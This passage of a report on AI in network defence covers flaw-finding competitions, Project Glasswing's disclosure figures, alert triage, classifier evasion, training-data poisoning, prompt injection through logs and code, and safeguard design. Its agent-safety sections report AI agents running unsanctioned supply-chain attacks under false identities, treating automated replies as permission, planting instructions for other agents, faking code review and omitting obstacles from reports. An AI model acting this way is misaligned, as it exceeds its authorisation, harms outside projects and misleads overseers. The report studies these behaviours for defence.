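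| Reading sequence data | Labels a fragment as probably viral | Explains a match to a reviewer | Chooses and runs further analyses |

An agent can save the most time, but its mistakes take effect before anyone has a chance to correct them.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The clearest test of AI at finding and fixing software flaws is a competition that DARPA, the US military research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to work on real open-source programs without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws, so they could count the ones the systems missed. According to *SoK*, a study by participants and organisers (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), seven systems ran for about 143 hours in the August 2025 final, each with $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models.

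In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later put the number at 25, of which the systems patched 12.

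DARPA's average cost of about $152 is per task rather than per flaw fixed. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could be a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, a judgement on someone else's report or a bundle linking these, so each of the seven teams could have several successes on one flaw. Total spending was $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. That overstates what a single team would spend per flaw, because the seven often duplicated one another's work.

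Much of the success came from older methods. *Fuzzing* means feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs until one makes it crash, and it needs no AI. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary fuzzing, under good laboratory conditions, could find 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The teams found 22 that it missed, mostly by using language models. Some of these flaws appeared only when the input followed a complicated format, such as a PDF containing a particular kind of form, which random changes almost never produce.

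Reliability mattered as much as sophisticated techniques. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues think a system that used only basic techniques but kept running would have finished in the top three.

AI-written patches can pass every automatic check and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, a proof of each planted flaw. It wrote patches that passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them. A typical mistake was to stop an infinite loop by limiting the number of iterations without fixing the cause. Running Claude Code and a second agent on all the flaws cost $341, while checking their patches by hand took two person-weeks. The agents used a model from February 2025, and a current one would probably make fewer such mistakes.

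The finalists' tools kept finding flaws after the competition. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 in real software, and that DARPA paid prizes for the work.

### Big Sleep and CodeMender

In October 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found its first publicly reported flaw in SQLite, a database program inside most phones and web browsers. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day. They had not yet released the faulty version, so users didn't have to install anything.

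CodeMender, which Google DeepMind announced in October 2025, writes fixes by tracing the cause of a flaw, changing the code, and testing whether the change removes the flaw without breaking anything else. Google said CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in six months and that people reviewed every one before sending it. That figure includes only fixes good enough to send, so it doesn't measure how often CodeMender gets a fix wrong.

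CodeMender can also add automatic length checks to old C code. A program with these checks stops when an input is too long, much as a Rust program does, without anyone having to rewrite it. The checks protect against flaws that neither people nor AI systems have found yet.

### Project Glasswing

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected defenders its Mythos Preview model while keeping it from the public. Its April launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft among the partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source groups. It wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other developers to have similar models soon, and some of those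 models to reach attackers. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) progress report. Outsiders can't check this figure, because most of the flaws were in the partners' own products. The report gives a clearer result for the Firefox browser, whose maker, Mozilla, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version while testing Mythos Preview. An earlier Claude model had found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, 2026).

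More is known about open-source software, for which Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. The table gives those for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

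Maintainers, who look after open-source programs, had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic reported. Some reports were recent, so more patches will follow. But Anthropic also said in May that the number was low partly because its reports were recent, when maintainers had patched 14 per cent of the more serious flaws.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports far fewer fixes, 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German trade site, explains the difference. VulnCheck, which sells data on flaws, counted only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while the 629 include every fix that maintainers released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger number seems the better measure.

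The 94 per cent confirmation rate covers only the 17 per cent of findings that outside firms reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the rate includes duplicates and genuine bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. Maintainers also rate the flaws as less severe than Claude does. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among findings both had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent.

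Anthropic says that human review limits the pace and that it has confirmed flaws it hasn't had the capacity to report. It sent 3,225 of its reports straight to maintainers without outside review, in some cases at the maintainers' request. The maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to check the reports themselves. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 such reports and confirmed six as minor flaws, with nine undecided. By May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down.

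VulnCheck also argues that the flaws matter little to attackers, who have used only two of the 442 it traced to Anthropic. That is 0.45 per cent, about twice the share Google found for all flaws disclosed in 2026, but two cases are too few to support a conclusion. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic withholds the details needed to judge its results. Mosk's comparison of firms with and without access, which remains the best independent evidence, found many more disclosed flaws but no measurable change in attacks.

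### Sorting alerts

Companies that sell AI make large claims about what it adds to defensive tools. Amazon Web Services says AI cut one log analysis from six hours to seven minutes, but the time saved doesn't measure how many attacks the faster analysis missed. Anthropic says Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. The bank might also have stopped the transfer by calling the customer back on a number already on file.

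Microsoft has tested its advising model, Security Copilot, in randomised trials. In a 2023 trial, novices using the tool were 44 per cent more accurate and 26 per cent faster at security tasks than those without it. In a later trial, experienced analysts using it were only 7 per cent more accurate but 22 per cent faster. Random assignment makes the comparisons fair, but Microsoft sells the product and chose the tasks. Its researchers also found that companies using the tool resolved incidents about 30 per cent faster. Those companies had chosen to adopt it, so other improvements may explain part of the difference.

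Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, studied how analysts use such a model in their everyday work. Over ten months, 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked it 3,090 questions. They mostly wanted help understanding a command or wording a report, and they asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only 4 per cent of the questions. The study didn't measure whether the analysts caught more attacks.

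Letting AI close alerts by itself would save more work. Take the company whose monitor raises 10,000 false alarms a day and catches about ten real attacks. Suppose an agent closes 95 per cent of the false alarms and wrongly closes 5 per cent of the real ones. Five or six analysts could examine the roughly 510 alarms that remain, instead of the 104 needed before, but the company would miss one more attack every two days. That could be worthwhile for a company with six analysts, who could never have looked at most of the 10,000 alarms anyway.

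A company can't tell from a product brochure whether an AI agent's real error rates are 5 per cent or 25. It would have to test the agent on alarms from its own network, including some from staged attacks, because many harmless alarms make sense only to someone who knows that network.

### Recognising unfamiliar viruses

AI may help sewage monitoring with its hardest problem, detecting a virus unlike any in the databases. In 2024 researchers in China and Australia described LucaProt, a classifier that identifies the enzyme RNA viruses use to copy themselves. It uses the protein's likely shape as well as its sequence, so it can detect versions of the enzyme too different from known ones for ordinary sequence comparison to find. In genetic data from 10,487 samples, it found signs of about 162,000 virus species, including some 70,500 new to science.

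The LucaProt study surveyed existing data, and it doesn't show that the tool would give early warning of an epidemic. Most of the viruses it found probably don't infect people. A laboratory that found one in sewage would still have to measure how common it was each week to see whether it was spreading, and those counts don't require AI.

### Do fast attacks require AI in the defence?

The usual argument for AI in network defence is that people are too slow. The agents in the PaperCut campaign took over some networks within minutes, so a defence that waits for a person will often be too late.

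This is a good argument for automation, but automation doesn't have to involve AI. In the 2021 break-in at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, the monitoring software raised an alarm after two minutes, but analysts didn't react until more than three hours later. A fixed rule could have disconnected the server at once. Better detection, with or without AI, would have saved at most two minutes. Hugging Face had an AI system that linked the warning signs of its break-in, but the weekend still seems to have delayed the response.

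AI helps more where a fixed rule can't tell an attack from ordinary work. For instance, an accountant's agent may open 4,000 files at night for a good reason. An AI system could compare the task the accountant gave the agent with the files it opened, in seconds and for every such case. If they don't match, the system needs either permission to stop the activity or someone awake to respond.

### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

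Even if both sides use the same model, the defender may get more out of it. The maker of a program has the source code, design notes and tests, while an attacker may have only the finished product. The maker can also search for flaws for weeks before release, on its own machines, where a crash harms nobody and no alarm interrupts the search. An attacker who finds a flaw has to turn it into a working exploit and complete the rest of the attack chain, while the maker only has to repair it, and one fix can protect every customer.

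Parts of this argument don't apply to open-source software, because attackers can read the source code too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's warning that AI agents can build exploits from public clues about a flaw. Open-source developers often discuss and test a fix in public before users can install it, so an attacker may have a working exploit before users are protected.

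Searching at leisure also finds more flaws than anyone can quickly repair. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran an unreleased model on Linux in October 2026 and, for about $1.2 million, got 948 working exploits that turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the Linux developers, who have to repair all of them, while an attacker with the same model needs a way onto the machine and only one exploit, at a cost of about $1,279.

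Errors also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. An attacker can try again if an AI-written exploit fails, but a faulty AI-written patch may crash a hospital's computers. Defenders therefore have to test each patch, which gives attackers extra time.

A later edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have repeatedly seen a second researcher independently find a flaw that AI tools had already identified. This overlap probably helps defenders, and it weakens Eric Rescorla's argument that defensive searching removes few of the flaws attackers have. It also makes leaving a reported flaw unrepaired for 90 days riskier.

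### Finding flaws faster than people install fixes

The defender's advantage goes mainly to software makers. A hospital or school benefits only when it installs the fix, and releasing a fix also shows attackers where to look. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and AI raises the number its maker finds and fixes from 20 to 80. The table shows how much a group of hospitals would benefit, depending on the share of installations they complete in time.

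| Fixes released | Share installed in time | Flaws closed | Flaws public but still open | Flaws not yet found by the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 12 | 8 | 80 |
| 80 | 60% | 48 | 32 | 20 |
| 80 | 95% | 76 | 4 | 20 |

With AI and no change in the hospitals' habits, the number of open flaws falls from 88 to 52, but the number that attackers can study by comparing versions rises from 8 to 32. Whether the hospitals are better off depends on whether their attackers can find unknown flaws or only copy published ones. If the hospitals also install 95 per cent of the fixes in time, they are better off against both kinds of attacker.

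The volume of fixes is already growing fast. Microsoft's monthly update for November 2026 repaired nearly 1,100 flaws, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025, Hackaday reports. Microsoft bundles the fixes, so customers don't have to install each one separately, but a bigger update contains more changes that could break something. Installing fixes takes much longer than finding flaws. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes a report by IBM and Red Hat, which sell software and support. The report cites a study that found half of the known flaws in components from outside suppliers were still open after 358 days.

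AI can speed up some of this work by listing which machines run a vulnerable component, testing an update on a copy of the hospital's systems and writing the code that adapts an old application to the update. Anthropic says customers used one of its public models to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, much faster than open-source maintainers, largely because the customers were fixing their own code. The hospital still has to decide when it can restart the server that runs its pharmacy.

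A fix can take weeks to reach the servers that need it, as happened with a flaw that Anthropic reported in Linux. The flaw could let a stranger take full control of some servers over the internet, through a feature called multipath TCP. The Linux developers released a fix in mid-October 2026, but by 31 October, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for many of the world's servers, had not finished preparing their own versions. By then a security researcher had counted about 2.1 million servers that accepted multipath TCP connections and had seen strangers scanning for them. Owners who didn't want to wait could switch the feature off and restart the programs that used it.

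## What new risks AI brings into the tools, and how to limit them

Adding AI to a defence gives attackers another target. An AI tool's response depends on what it reads, and attackers write much of what a security tool reads. A firewall rule that blocks an address, by contrast, blocks it whatever the sender writes. AI tools also make mistakes that no attacker caused.

### Inputs crafted to fool a classifier

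A classifier may rely on features unrelated to harm. If a certain kind of text appeared almost only in harmless programs in its training data, the classifier may rate a malicious program as safer for containing that text. An attacker can then change the score by adding the text, without changing what the program does.

In 2019, researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, copied harmless material from a legitimate program into known malicious ones, and antivirus software made by Cylance then accepted most of them. Cylance corrected the weakness, but newer safeguards have weaknesses too. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique for getting past the safeguards, including classifiers, of the best-defended AI systems.

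An attacker may also be able to tamper with the training data. In October 2025, AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a language model a hidden fault at every model size they tested. A company that retrains a classifier on data from its own network therefore needs to know who could have written that data.

Developers can add disguised attacks to the classifier's training examples, but this mainly helps against disguises they have thought of. How the classifier fits in with older checks matters more. Suppose a hospital examines any file that either its fixed rules or its classifier flags. Someone who fools the classifier still has to get past the rules, so the hospital is no worse off than before it bought the classifier. But if the hospital lets the classifier clear files that the rules have flagged, someone who fools it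 can get an attack through that the rules alone would have caught. The first arrangement is safer but produces more false alarms, and companies often buy a classifier to reduce them.

### Instructions hidden in logs and code

A *prompt injection* is text planted in data that an AI tool reads and then treats as an instruction. An outsider can often write to a company's logs without breaking in. A failed login may record the attempted user name, and a request to a website records the address the visitor asked for. If a language model later summarises the log, it receives this text along with the analyst's instructions. Attackers can similarly plant text in the comments of program code.

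Britain's NCSC warned developers in December 2025 not to treat prompt injection like an ordinary software flaw. Programmers can prevent the comparable attack on databases by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. The NCSC thinks there may never be a complete fix, so it advises developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. Rescorla likewise recommends assuming that a system will misbehave once it has read anything from a third party.

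In July 2026, during AISI's tests of hacking skills, an agent proposed a change to a real open-source project and hid instructions in it for other coding agents. According to the software developer Simon Willison, a second agent then pretended to have reviewed the code. A human maintainer rejected the malicious code, but an AI reviewer with permission to accept changes might have followed the hidden instructions. AISI reviewed 122 test runs and found that agents had gone beyond the limits of the tests 19 times, across 10 runs.

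Prompt injection can also make minor software flaws dangerous. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, which can use websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI found two ordinary flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because the product had other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and got past several AI-based protections about half the time. This could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

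A model that reads logs needs few permissions. The company could allow it only three answers for each alarm, "close", "keep" or "urgent", and have an ordinary program carry out the answer. Text hidden in the logs might still cause a wrong answer, but it couldn't make the model change a password or send the logs to a stranger. A fixed rule could also prevent the model from closing any alarm that involves an administrator's account. But a model restricted in this way can't investigate anything itself.

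### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also do something its owner never allowed, even if no one has planted an instruction. Developers train agents to complete difficult tasks, and sometimes the only way to complete one is to break a rule. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test.

AISI tested three OpenAI models for this behaviour in simulated hacking exercises (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, September 2026). The instructions listed certain internal networks as permitted targets. Most exercises began with a summary of earlier attempts, all of which had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the replies to the agents' actions, so nothing reached a real system. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers,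 model-side safeguards that would probably have blocked much of the activity.

In a *supply-chain attack*, an attacker plants malicious code in a component that the target uses. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code to an outside open-source project in 29 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI ran GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios. Astra typically created a false identity, wrote to the project's maintainer and hid the purpose of its code. Many runs ended earlier because Astra couldn't solve a simulated CAPTCHA or get an email address, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

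Clearer instructions helped a good deal. In the ten scenarios where Astra had most often broken the limits, it acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Adding such a sentence is easy, but an agent that still ignores its limits in 8 per cent of difficult cases shouldn't have access to anything its owner can't risk losing.

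Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of the runs in those ten scenarios. The same automated reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes even after noting that the reply was automated. An approval system should therefore refuse by default. If an agent asks to change a firewall rule, the firewall should wait for a signed approval of that particular change, which the agent can't produce itself.

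Souly and colleagues say the study's main limitation is that Astra may behave differently when it recognises a simulation. AISI's review of the transcripts and earlier incidents suggests that similar behaviour is possible outside simulations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

OpenAI's own test ranked the models the other way round. On difficult or impossible tasks based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of them. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, according to OpenAI's safety documentation. Both rankings could be accurate, because the scenarios differed. So a company choosing an agent can't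 assume that a score of zero on one test will carry over to its own network.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and telling users what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Persistence makes an agent useful, but it can also lead the agent to carry on when it should stop and ask.

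Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the model's published safety assessment, quoted by the blogger TheZvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. An agent's account is therefore poor evidence of what it did. A company using agents needs logs from the machines themselves, stored where the agents can't change them.

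The permissions also have to withstand an agent that is good at hacking. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards turned off, had broken into a simulated network with strong security controls in every completed run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that this does not show the models could evade a capable security team. A company that gives an agent a restricted account should therefore monitor that account as closely as it would a contractor's.

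### Models that make the same mistakes

A company might use a second model to check the first, but this helps less than it seems to if both make the same mistakes, just as two layers of security are weaker if they share an administrator password.

In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The same year, Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that when one language model graded another's answers, it tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it.

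An attacker can exploit these similarities. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues developed jailbreaks on small open-weight models, then tried them on commercial models they couldn't inspect. The jailbreaks worked about half the time against GPT-4 but only about 2 per cent of the time against Claude 2. Because models differ this much in the weaknesses they share, a company has to test the ones it plans to use.

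The alarm-sorting agent described earlier wrongly closes 5 per cent of a company's real alarms, so it misses one attack every two days. The company could add a second model that rechecks every closed alarm and also misses 5 per cent of real attacks. If the two models' mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.25 per cent of attacks, or one every 40 days. But if the second model repeats half of the first one's mistakes, both miss 2.5 per cent, or one every four days.

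To find out which case applies, the company should test the second model on real attacks that the first one missed. The second model's overall accuracy is little help, because it could catch 95 per cent of all attacks and still miss most of those the first one missed.

A check that works differently from a language model is usually better than another model. A decoy server will raise an alarm when an intruder touches it, even if every language model has judged the intruder's activity harmless. A person can also provide a different check, but only by looking at the original evidence, because an analyst who reads only the model's summary is likely to repeat its mistake.

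Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) expect that companies may eventually run too many interacting agents for people to oversee without AI. Their paper, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, draws on a workshop of 30 experts. If that happens, shared errors will become harder to avoid, and companies will have more reason to keep some checks that use no AI.

### A false gun alarm in Baltimore County

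On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School in Maryland after football practice. He was holding a bag of crisps. Omnilert's software, which looks for guns in pictures from school cameras, flagged him. Police arrived, many with guns drawn, handcuffed the four boys and found no weapon.

Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published a timeline of that evening. The time police were sent comes from a lawsuit the four students filed in November 2026.

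| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert sent the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police sergeant reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 | The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station |
| 7:21 | Police sent officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrived |

CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system* places the cancellation after the search, but the lawsuit and the district's timeline both place it before.

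IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports a lawsuit's allegations that the alert carried a 90 per cent confidence rating and that an Omnilert employee approved the picture before the school received it. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. A 90 per cent rating does not mean that nine in ten such alerts show a gun. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that fewer than 1 per cent of the district's thousands of alerts needed a police response, according to The Baltimore Banner. A principal who knew that figure might have treated the picture more cautiously.

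The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says the Inspector General found that 99 per cent of alerts were false positives. This differs slightly from the share of alerts that needed no response, because an alert that correctly identifies a police officer's gun may not need one. The students' lawyer says the county has 12 false positives a day, which would be about 2,160 over a 180-day school year. The Inspector General found no bias in the system but called for more training. All four students are Black, and their lawsuit alleges civil rights violations.

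People tend to trust automated alarms too much, a habit called *automation bias*. In a 1999 experiment with a simulated flying task, Linda Skitka and colleagues found that people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid were worse at monitoring than people with no aid. But the Kenwood case is not simply an example of this, because three people looked at the picture and correctly rejected the alarm. School officials say the principal didn't know about the cancellation, though according to the lawsuit, the software sent her a notice.

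Jenkins and colleagues list what a person needs to oversee an AI system effectively: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. The three reviewers had the information and the authority to cancel the alert, but they could not stop a copy of the picture from reaching the police by another route.

Omnilert said afterwards that "a canceled alert must stay canceled" (WMAR-2 News, *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). The software could mark the picture as cancelled wherever anyone opens it, but that wouldn't change a screenshot already taken. A better safeguard would be for the police dispatcher to ring the school safety office before sending armed officers, which applies the call-back rule for payments to an alarm. The call would delay the response to a real gun by perhaps a minute, and people could die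 as a result, so the dispatcher might send officers at once and radio the answer while they were driving. At Kenwood, the officers would have learned of the cancellation before they arrived.

The same company's system also missed a real gun. At Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, a student fired ten shots in 17 seconds, killing another student and then himself. Omnilert said the shooter had not shown the gun to the cameras running its software, according to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026). A better classifier would not have helped, because a camera can't detect a gun inside a bag. The school had no metal detectors, which critics of its security say would probably have found the gun.

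### Comparing the limits

Five limits cover most of these risks, but each has its own gaps.

| Limit | Most useful against | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises, and a rule or a person decides | Hidden instructions, agents exceeding their authority | People can be slow, or approve by habit |
| The company accepts AI output only after a test or proof | Faulty patches, shared errors | The test may leave something out |
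| The AI takes only reversible actions | False alarms | The harm done meanwhile may be permanent |
| The AI has minimal access | Hidden instructions, agents exceeding their authority | Someone has to define the access in advance |
| Staff keep and rehearse a method without AI | Failure of the AI tool itself | Practice takes time and money |

Leaving decisions to people can make a response too slow. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. OpenAI's monitoring software raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, according to Mint. A fixed rule could have paused the run immediately, and staff could have restarted it if the alarm had been false.

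Tests work best when the answer is hard to find but easy to check. If an AI tool reports an input that crashes a program, the company can run the program on that input to confirm it. Patches are harder to check, because a faulty one can pass every automatic test. A machine-checked proof, like the one for the seL4 kernel, gives more assurance. A small conventional program checks each step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. People still have to make sure that the proof covers the right property.

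Whether an action can be undone depends on how the company designs it. An AI tool can move a suspicious file to a locked folder instead of deleting it, or block an address for an hour unless someone renews the block. The tool must not be able to disable whatever would be used to undo its actions. If it can delete the backups, moving the file to a locked folder offers little protection.

Minimal access is probably the most useful of the five limits, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing that something has gone wrong. It works the same way against a hidden instruction, an overreaching agent and an honest mistake. But it also takes the most work to maintain, since every new task may need a new permission.

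The fallback matters most where computers control physical equipment. In December 2025 America's CISA and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies say that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in industrial plants. They want people to remain responsible for those decisions, and plants to be able to keep running safely if the AI fails. Eurasia Review's analysis also argues against letting defensive AI shut down a plant indiscriminately. It recommends leaving the most serious interventions to accountable operators who have rehearsed the recovery.

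An operator who has let an AI system balance a plant's pumps for three years may no longer be able to do it by hand. The plant could switch the system off for one shift a month, when nothing is wrong, to keep operators in practice and to see which jobs have come to depend on the AI. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also wants organisations to practise their response to attacks, and to be able to isolate and recover compromised systems while keeping critical services running.

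### When to act automatically

A simple calculation helps to decide which actions a tool may take without asking anyone. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that acting would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Rearranging this gives the break-even chance, above which the tool should act:

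*p* > *C* / (*L* + *C*)

If acting also costs something when the attack is real, the company should subtract that cost from *L*.

Suppose an alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being real and the attack would cost $1 million. Isolating a laptop costs $2,000 if the alarm is false, and stopping a plant costs $500,000. The table also includes a third option, cutting the plant's outside connections, which costs $20,000 and would prevent $600,000 of the $1 million loss.

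| Action | Expected loss prevented | Expected cost of a false alarm | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | $50,000 | $1,900 | 0.2% |
| Cut the plant's outside connections | $30,000 | $19,000 | 3.2% |
| Stop the plant | $50,000 | $475,000 | 33% |

The tool should isolate the laptop and cut the connections on its own, but a person should decide whether to stop the plant. A narrower action can be worthwhile when a drastic one isn't, even if it prevents less of the loss. Preparing narrower actions in advance may therefore be cheaper than making the alarms accurate enough to justify drastic ones.

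The chance *p* must come from the company's record of real and false alarms, not from the AI's score. At Kenwood, the AI's rating of 90 per cent would have justified almost any action, but the actual chance was below 1 per cent, which justified very little. If only one in 1,000 of a monitor's alarms is real, even isolating a laptop fails the test, because it would prevent $1,000 of loss on average at a cost of $1,998.

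The formula compares acting now with never acting. If an analyst would look at the alarm within ten minutes, *L* should include only the loss in those ten minutes. At three in the morning, when nobody will look for four hours, *L* is much larger, so a company could reasonably let its tools do more at night than during the day.

An attacker can also take advantage of automatic responses. If a plant stops whenever a certain alarm sounds, an intruder can stop it by setting off the alarm, without reaching the controls. That would lower *p*, and the company couldn't predict the drop from past records. The company can limit the number of automatic actions per hour and require a person to approve any beyond that. The limit also reduces the harm from ordinary mistakes, because isolating the hundredth laptop in a morning does far more harm than isolating the first if the help desk can restore only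 ten.

Some harms don't fit the formula well. A hospital can't reasonably assign a number to the harm of disconnecting a ventilator, so it should forbid that action outright and use the formula only for other actions.

### How much to allow each kind of AI

Adding a *narrow classifier* to a defence brings very little new risk if the classifier can only raise alarms. It might flag extra files for analysts to examine, or extra DNA orders for a biologist to review. The main drawback is the time they spend on false alarms. The risk grows when the classifier can clear things that other checks have flagged, or when an alarm leads directly to the use of force, as it did at Kenwood.

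A language model that advises an analyst is fairly safe if it can read only what the job requires and can't send anything outside the company. It can still mislead the analyst through a mistake or through text an intruder planted in the logs. The analyst should check the original records before making any decision that would be hard to undo, although this uses up some of the time the model saves.

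Any current *agent* used to defend a network adds new risk, because it combines the weaknesses of a model that only gives advice with the power to act. The risk can still be worth taking for work whose results are easy to check and undo, such as searching a copy of a program for flaws or isolating office laptops, up to a fixed number. An agent shouldn't be able to approve its own requests, change its own logs or stop a physical process. If a company can't enforce those limits with controls outside the model, it should use the agent only for advice.

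## How much of the risk these defences can carry

Governments can strengthen society against attacks, and they can limit what AI models do and who may use them. Almost nobody proposes relying on only one of these approaches. People disagree about which deserves most of the money and effort, and much of that disagreement is about how soon attackers will get powerful models and how long hospitals, utilities and other likely victims need to prepare.

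### The case for putting resilience first

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call restrictions on models brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. If someone finds a much cheaper way to train a capable model, the restriction stops protecting anybody. Resilience spreads the defences out, so one hospital's backups still work after another hospital's firewall fails.

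They compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls have required inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and they work as well as they do because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and its main techniques are public knowledge. To keep a dangerous ability away from everyone, a government would have to license open-weight releases, then control paid access to other models, and perhaps restrict where researchers may work. The US government once tried something similar with encryption software, limiting exports and opening a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

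Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They object to what they call extraordinary measures, which address harms that haven't happened yet, burden companies that didn't cause the harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They want a stronger justification the more of these features a measure has.

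The precedents for relying on these defences are weaker than they look. Fuzzers and similar tools have found software flaws faster than people for years, anyone can download them, and defenders have made good use of them. But a fuzzer only finds the flaw, and a person then had to write the exploit and attack the victims. In the PaperCut campaign, AI agents did nearly all of that work too. Society also learned to cope with internet worms by suffering from them, and it can't learn the same way from a pathogen that kills millions of people in its first outbreak.

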